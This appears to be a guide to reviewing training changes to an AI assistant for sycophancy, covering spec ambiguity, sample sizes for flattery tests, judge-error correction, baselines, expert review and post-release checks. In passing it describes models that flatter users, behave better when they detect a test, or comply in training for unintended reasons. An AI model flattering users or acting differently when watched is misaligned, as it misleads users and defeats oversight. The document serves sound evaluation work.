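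OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a useful standard for such rules, which is that one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking them. OpenAI also tries to settle conflicts between rules explicitly. For example, its Model Spec includes rules for both warmth and honesty, and resolves the conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies that amount to sycophancy. However, in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set one principle against another, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in such specs.

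A carelessly worded rule can make a good answer fail. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against an OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm, which required generic advice and a disclaimer. AI judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save a life. If a company had used those scores as a reward, it would have trained its model to be less helpful in an emergency.

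The team can catch some of these problems by asking two people to label the same 100 answers separately, using only the written claims. If they agree on fewer than 80, the threshold WCAG 2.0 used for its criteria, the team should rewrite the claims. Abrokwah and Ghaleb similarly refined their checklist for GitHub files over three rounds, trying it on sample files and revising or removing criteria they could not clearly observe.

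AI models can help with this check, but their agreement with the intended answers is easy to misread. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test of whether a model follows a constitution. It reports that two strong models chose the intended answer on 94.2% and 92.9% of a sample of questions without seeing the constitution, and that one of them reached 98.3% with it. The improvement suggests that the constitution determines the answers. But the high scores without it suggest that most of the questions test ordinary good sense, so they would not show much about whether a model follows this constitution in particular.

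Flattery will probably be harder to define than accessibility. It has no measure equivalent to a contrast ratio, and experienced accessibility auditors often disagreed with each other even when they had detailed criteria.

### Reading the change

A reviewer should read the edit while the engineer still has it in mind, because that timing worked for Infer. The reviewer can find out by reading whose ratings count, whether the weight matches the proposal, which other changes will go into the same training run, and whether the company can restore the old model quickly.

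However, the reviewer cannot detect the flattery by reading the new line, because it arises only during training. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers that agree with them and 65% of answers that correct them. The new line then rewards agreement slightly more than correction, many thousands of times, and the model may learn to agree with users even on subjects that nobody rated.

Whether this happens depends on the ratings, the other reward signals and the model's existing habits, none of which appear in the edit. The same line might be harmless in a coding assistant whose users mostly judge an answer by whether the program runs. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

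Reading is therefore less useful here than it was for Infer's bugs, and a reader can at best produce a list of behaviours to test. The list would include flattery, as well as refusals and admissions of uncertainty, both of which users may dislike.

### How many false alarms to expect

An AI system will probably do much of this reading, and most of its warnings may be wrong even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose the company makes 1,000 changes in a year and 20 of them breach a principle. If the system catches 80% of the breaches, it flags 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 changes, it adds 49 false alarms. In total, 16 of its 65 flags are right, and it misses four breaches.

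Engineers who learn that three in four flags are wrong may start to ignore them all. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about 26 flags, 16 of them still right. Catching every breach without reducing the false alarms would give 69 flags, 20 of them right, which would prevent more harm but do little to improve engineers' trust in the reviewer.

The company can tolerate false alarms more easily if a flag triggers a behavioural test instead of an immediate block. It has the resources to test 65 changes a year, but blocking 49 harmless ones would give managers a good argument for switching the reviewer off. The percentages here are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

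### How many prompts the test needs

OpenAI launched its flattering update without testing for flattery, so the company should measure flattery directly. To check the claim about disputed answers, it can run the flattery test described earlier on both versions and count how often each gives in.

Suppose the current version gives in 4% of the time and the company wants to detect a rise to 6%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent prompts, n, for each version:

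n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.06. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means that two equally flattering versions would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is:

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

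With only 200 prompts, the company would expect about 8 failures from the old version and 12 from the new one, and chance alone often produces a gap that size.

The prompts have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten prompts. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The company cares about the wider population because its users will not ask the questions in its test. Asking each question several times cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions, but it helps because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation was typically larger than the variation between questions.

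The company needs fewer prompts if it tests both versions on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula for separate sets of prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared this with a formula for shared prompts on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and the shared design typically needed less than half as many prompts. The shared-prompt formula subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the expression in square brackets above, where ρ measures how strongly the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If ρ is 0.5, the company needs about 950 prompts instead of 1,860.

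Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, which is to take the sample size that some calculators give for separate samples and multiply it by (1 − ρ). This gives about half the number of shared prompts needed, so a company that did it could approve a change after too small a test.

### Small rises that add up

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point, from 4% to 4.5%, takes about 25,500 independent prompts per version. A company that uses 1,860 per version has about an 11% chance of detecting it.

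Five such changes could therefore each pass and together raise the rate by 2.5 points, to 6.5%. If the five comparisons were independent, the chance of all five passing would be nearly 60%. But comparing the fifth version with the original on the same 1,860 prompts would have about a 93% chance of detecting the total rise.

The company should therefore compare every candidate with a fixed baseline as well as with the last version. Comparing with the last version helps identify which change caused a problem, and comparing with the baseline catches slow drift. The baseline should be a version whose level of flattery the company has deliberately accepted. If managers reset it at each release, the company will again be comparing each version only with the last.

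To keep a baseline, the team has to store the old model, or at least its answers, and rescore those answers whenever it changes the scoring method. It also has to add prompts as people start using the assistant in new ways, and run the old model on those too if it can.

### Scoring the answers

A program can often check whether the assistant has abandoned a correct answer. Judging whether it overpraised a business plan takes a person or another AI model, and an AI judge's mistakes can distort the result.

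Suppose the judge catches 90% of flattering answers and clears 95% of the others. If 4% of the answers are flattering, the judge flags 8.4%, because it wrongly flags some of the many honest answers. If 6% are flattering, it flags 10.1%. These errors make flattery look much more common but shrink the measured difference between the versions from 2 points to 1.7. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 4,560 prompts per version instead of 1,860.

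Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that corrects the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of flattering answers the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other answers it doesn't flag. In this example, the true rate of flattering answers is (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.06.

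The company has to estimate both shares by comparing the judge with people on a sample of answers, which can take a lot of labelling. In one case that Lee and colleagues calculated, about 200 labelled answers left an uncertainty range of ten percentage points, which would be too wide to detect a two-point rise. A more accurate judge needs fewer labels. Some of the uncertainty also cancels out when the same judge scores both versions, but only if it makes mistakes equally often on each. Training on user ratings might make the assistant's tone warmer, and the judge might wrongly count warmth as flattery, so people should label answers from both versions.

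Official guidance covers only part of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it deals mainly with what models can do, and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, such as a flattery test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on automated benchmarks, with comments open until March 2026. A company can use these documents' advice on statistics and scoring, but it will have to design the flattery test itself.

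### Testing the rest of the behaviour document

User ratings might also make the assistant less willing to refuse a dangerous request, so the company needs a broader test of whether the assistant follows its behaviour document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short explanation of what would comply. An AI grader scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and OpenAI counts the answer as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

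Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring with invented answers that people had labelled as compliant or not. Taking the median of five scores reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake the grader makes every time. They call the result a "low-resolution" view, which is fair because there are fewer than three prompts per clause. Even the overall score would reliably detect a difference between two versions near 87% only if it were at least roughly four to six points. It could show that a change did widespread damage, but it could easily miss a small rise in flattery.

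Ahmed and colleagues tested each statement in three companies' documents with 20 prompts. When each company's own model both answered and judged, about 82% of answers were compliant for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. A model may miss faults in its own answers, but using three companies' models as judges did not change the results much.

Long, adversarial conversations can find problems that single prompts miss. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit that divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and used an AI agent to pressure models over many turns. The violation rate fell from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2% for Sonnet 4.6. The audit could not establish whether the drop came from training on the constitution, other training, or the models' ability to recognise a test.

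An adversarial search is good for finding failures but not for estimating how often users will see them. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own searches, which it aimed at interesting failures and tailored to particular models. The company in the example should use everyday prompts to estimate how often its system flatters users, and add any new kind of failure from the adversarial search to later tests. It could also concentrate on rules that an ordinary well-behaved model would not follow by default. Anthropic does this, according to *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary.

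### Asking experts what the tests missed

Before anyone sees the test results, the company should ask perhaps eight experienced people to spend an hour using both versions of the assistant for their own work, without knowing which is new. They should describe any differences in their own words and say whether anything worries them. The company should not give them a questionnaire about flattery, because they would then look for flattery and perhaps miss something else.

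The experts should write their reports separately and discuss them afterwards. In Brajnik and colleagues' experiments, two novices' separate accessibility reports, once combined, missed fewer problems than joint reports agreed by pairs. This may not apply to reviews of an assistant's personality, because those reviewers had written criteria and the experts here have only their impressions.

GPT-4o's testers were right to feel uneasy, but one case does not show how often such feelings are right. The company should record every expert's concern, including those about versions it later released without trouble. After a few dozen reviews, it would have some idea of how much weight to give these concerns. Until then, a concern that two people raise independently should lead to a new test before release.

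### Making the decision

One named person should have the power to block the change and should set the conditions for approval before the results arrive. For example, she might approve a version only if the test rules out a rise of two points or more above the baseline. Finding no statistically significant rise would not be enough, because almost any change would produce that result in a very small test.

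Suppose the baseline gives in on 74 of 1,860 prompts (4.0%) and the new version on 104 (5.6%). If we treat these as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Two experts also report that the new version is slow to mention problems with their plans. Users in a small trial prefer it, but the ratings were part of its training, so she should give that result little weight, and she blocks the new version.

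The engineer then proposes using only thumbs-down ratings in which the user has identified a factual error. The company trains another version and tests it on 1,860 new prompts, so that tuning the model to the old ones would not help it pass. The baseline gives in on 76 and the new version on 81. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.0 percentage points to a rise of 1.6, so the version meets the condition. The product still gets some benefit from user feedback, and the two proposals and their results record how the review changed the design.

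The reviewer who decides whether a change can launch should not report to the manager whose launch she may delay. Homeland Security's first privacy officer got much of her leverage from similar independence. The release software should also block any version the reviewer hasn't approved, since an xAI employee was able to bypass a rule that existed only as a policy. The chief executive should have to sign a written explanation for overruling the reviewer.

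Chan suggests in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that AI developers could make one employee responsible for adherence and describe this arrangement in their published safety frameworks. It is uncertain how much difference such a post would make, because the evidence from Homeland Security comes from a few cases and an AI developer may release changes much faster than a department builds databases. The blocker will need a deputy, and a deadline for each decision, or managers will look for ways around her.

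### Retesting after release

The company should first release the new version to perhaps 5% of users and compare their conversations with everyone else's. It should repeat the flattery test after a day, a week and three months, because public monitors of websites found that both the first deadline and continued follow-up mattered. It also has to keep the old model ready so it can reverse the release quickly.

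The tests should include long conversations and the assistant's memory of earlier ones. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. A test that always starts a new conversation with no saved memories would miss this.

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so the company should also have people label a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. If flattery is much more common there than in the test, the company should distrust the test and write new prompts based on situations where users were flattered. The figures from real conversations will be less precise than the test's, because nobody knows in advance which answers are correct.

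Chan recommends that developers publish adherence results after release and keep accessible records of significant violations. This would help outsiders tell an isolated failure from a pattern. But he warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to make their principles vaguer or leave out difficult ones. A company could also report less flattery simply by defining it more narrowly.

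### Measuring the review itself

The company also needs to know whether its reviews are worth their cost. Each of the following measures helps, and people can distort each of them:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How people can game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes altered or blocked | Whether reviews affect the product | Engineers submit a bad draft that they already planned to improve, or reviewers demand trivial edits | Save the first proposal and count only edits that affect a tested behaviour |
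| Fix rate | Whether engineers correct reported problems | Reviewers report only easy problems, or managers weaken the principle | Group problems by severity and have someone else retest them against the old wording |
| Planted breaches caught | How many real breaches reviewers probably miss | Someone warns the reviewers, or reviewers flag everything | Let another team choose the cases and include harmless lookalikes |
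| Overrides | Whether the power to block is real | Managers press the reviewer privately, so she never objects on record | Record her recommendation before managers see it |
| Later incidents | What the reviews missed | The company stops looking or narrows its definition of an incident | Count problems in a random sample of conversations as well as complaints |

The share of blocked changes is hard to interpret alone, since a low share could mean that engineers are careful or that reviewers are inattentive. The planted breaches help distinguish the two, because the company already knows that reviewers should catch them.

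To test whether reviewers catch flattery, the company could save a model it knows to be sycophantic and occasionally submit it as an ordinary candidate, with a block in the release software to keep it from users. It would need many such cases to compare reviewers fairly, because a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted breaches could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.
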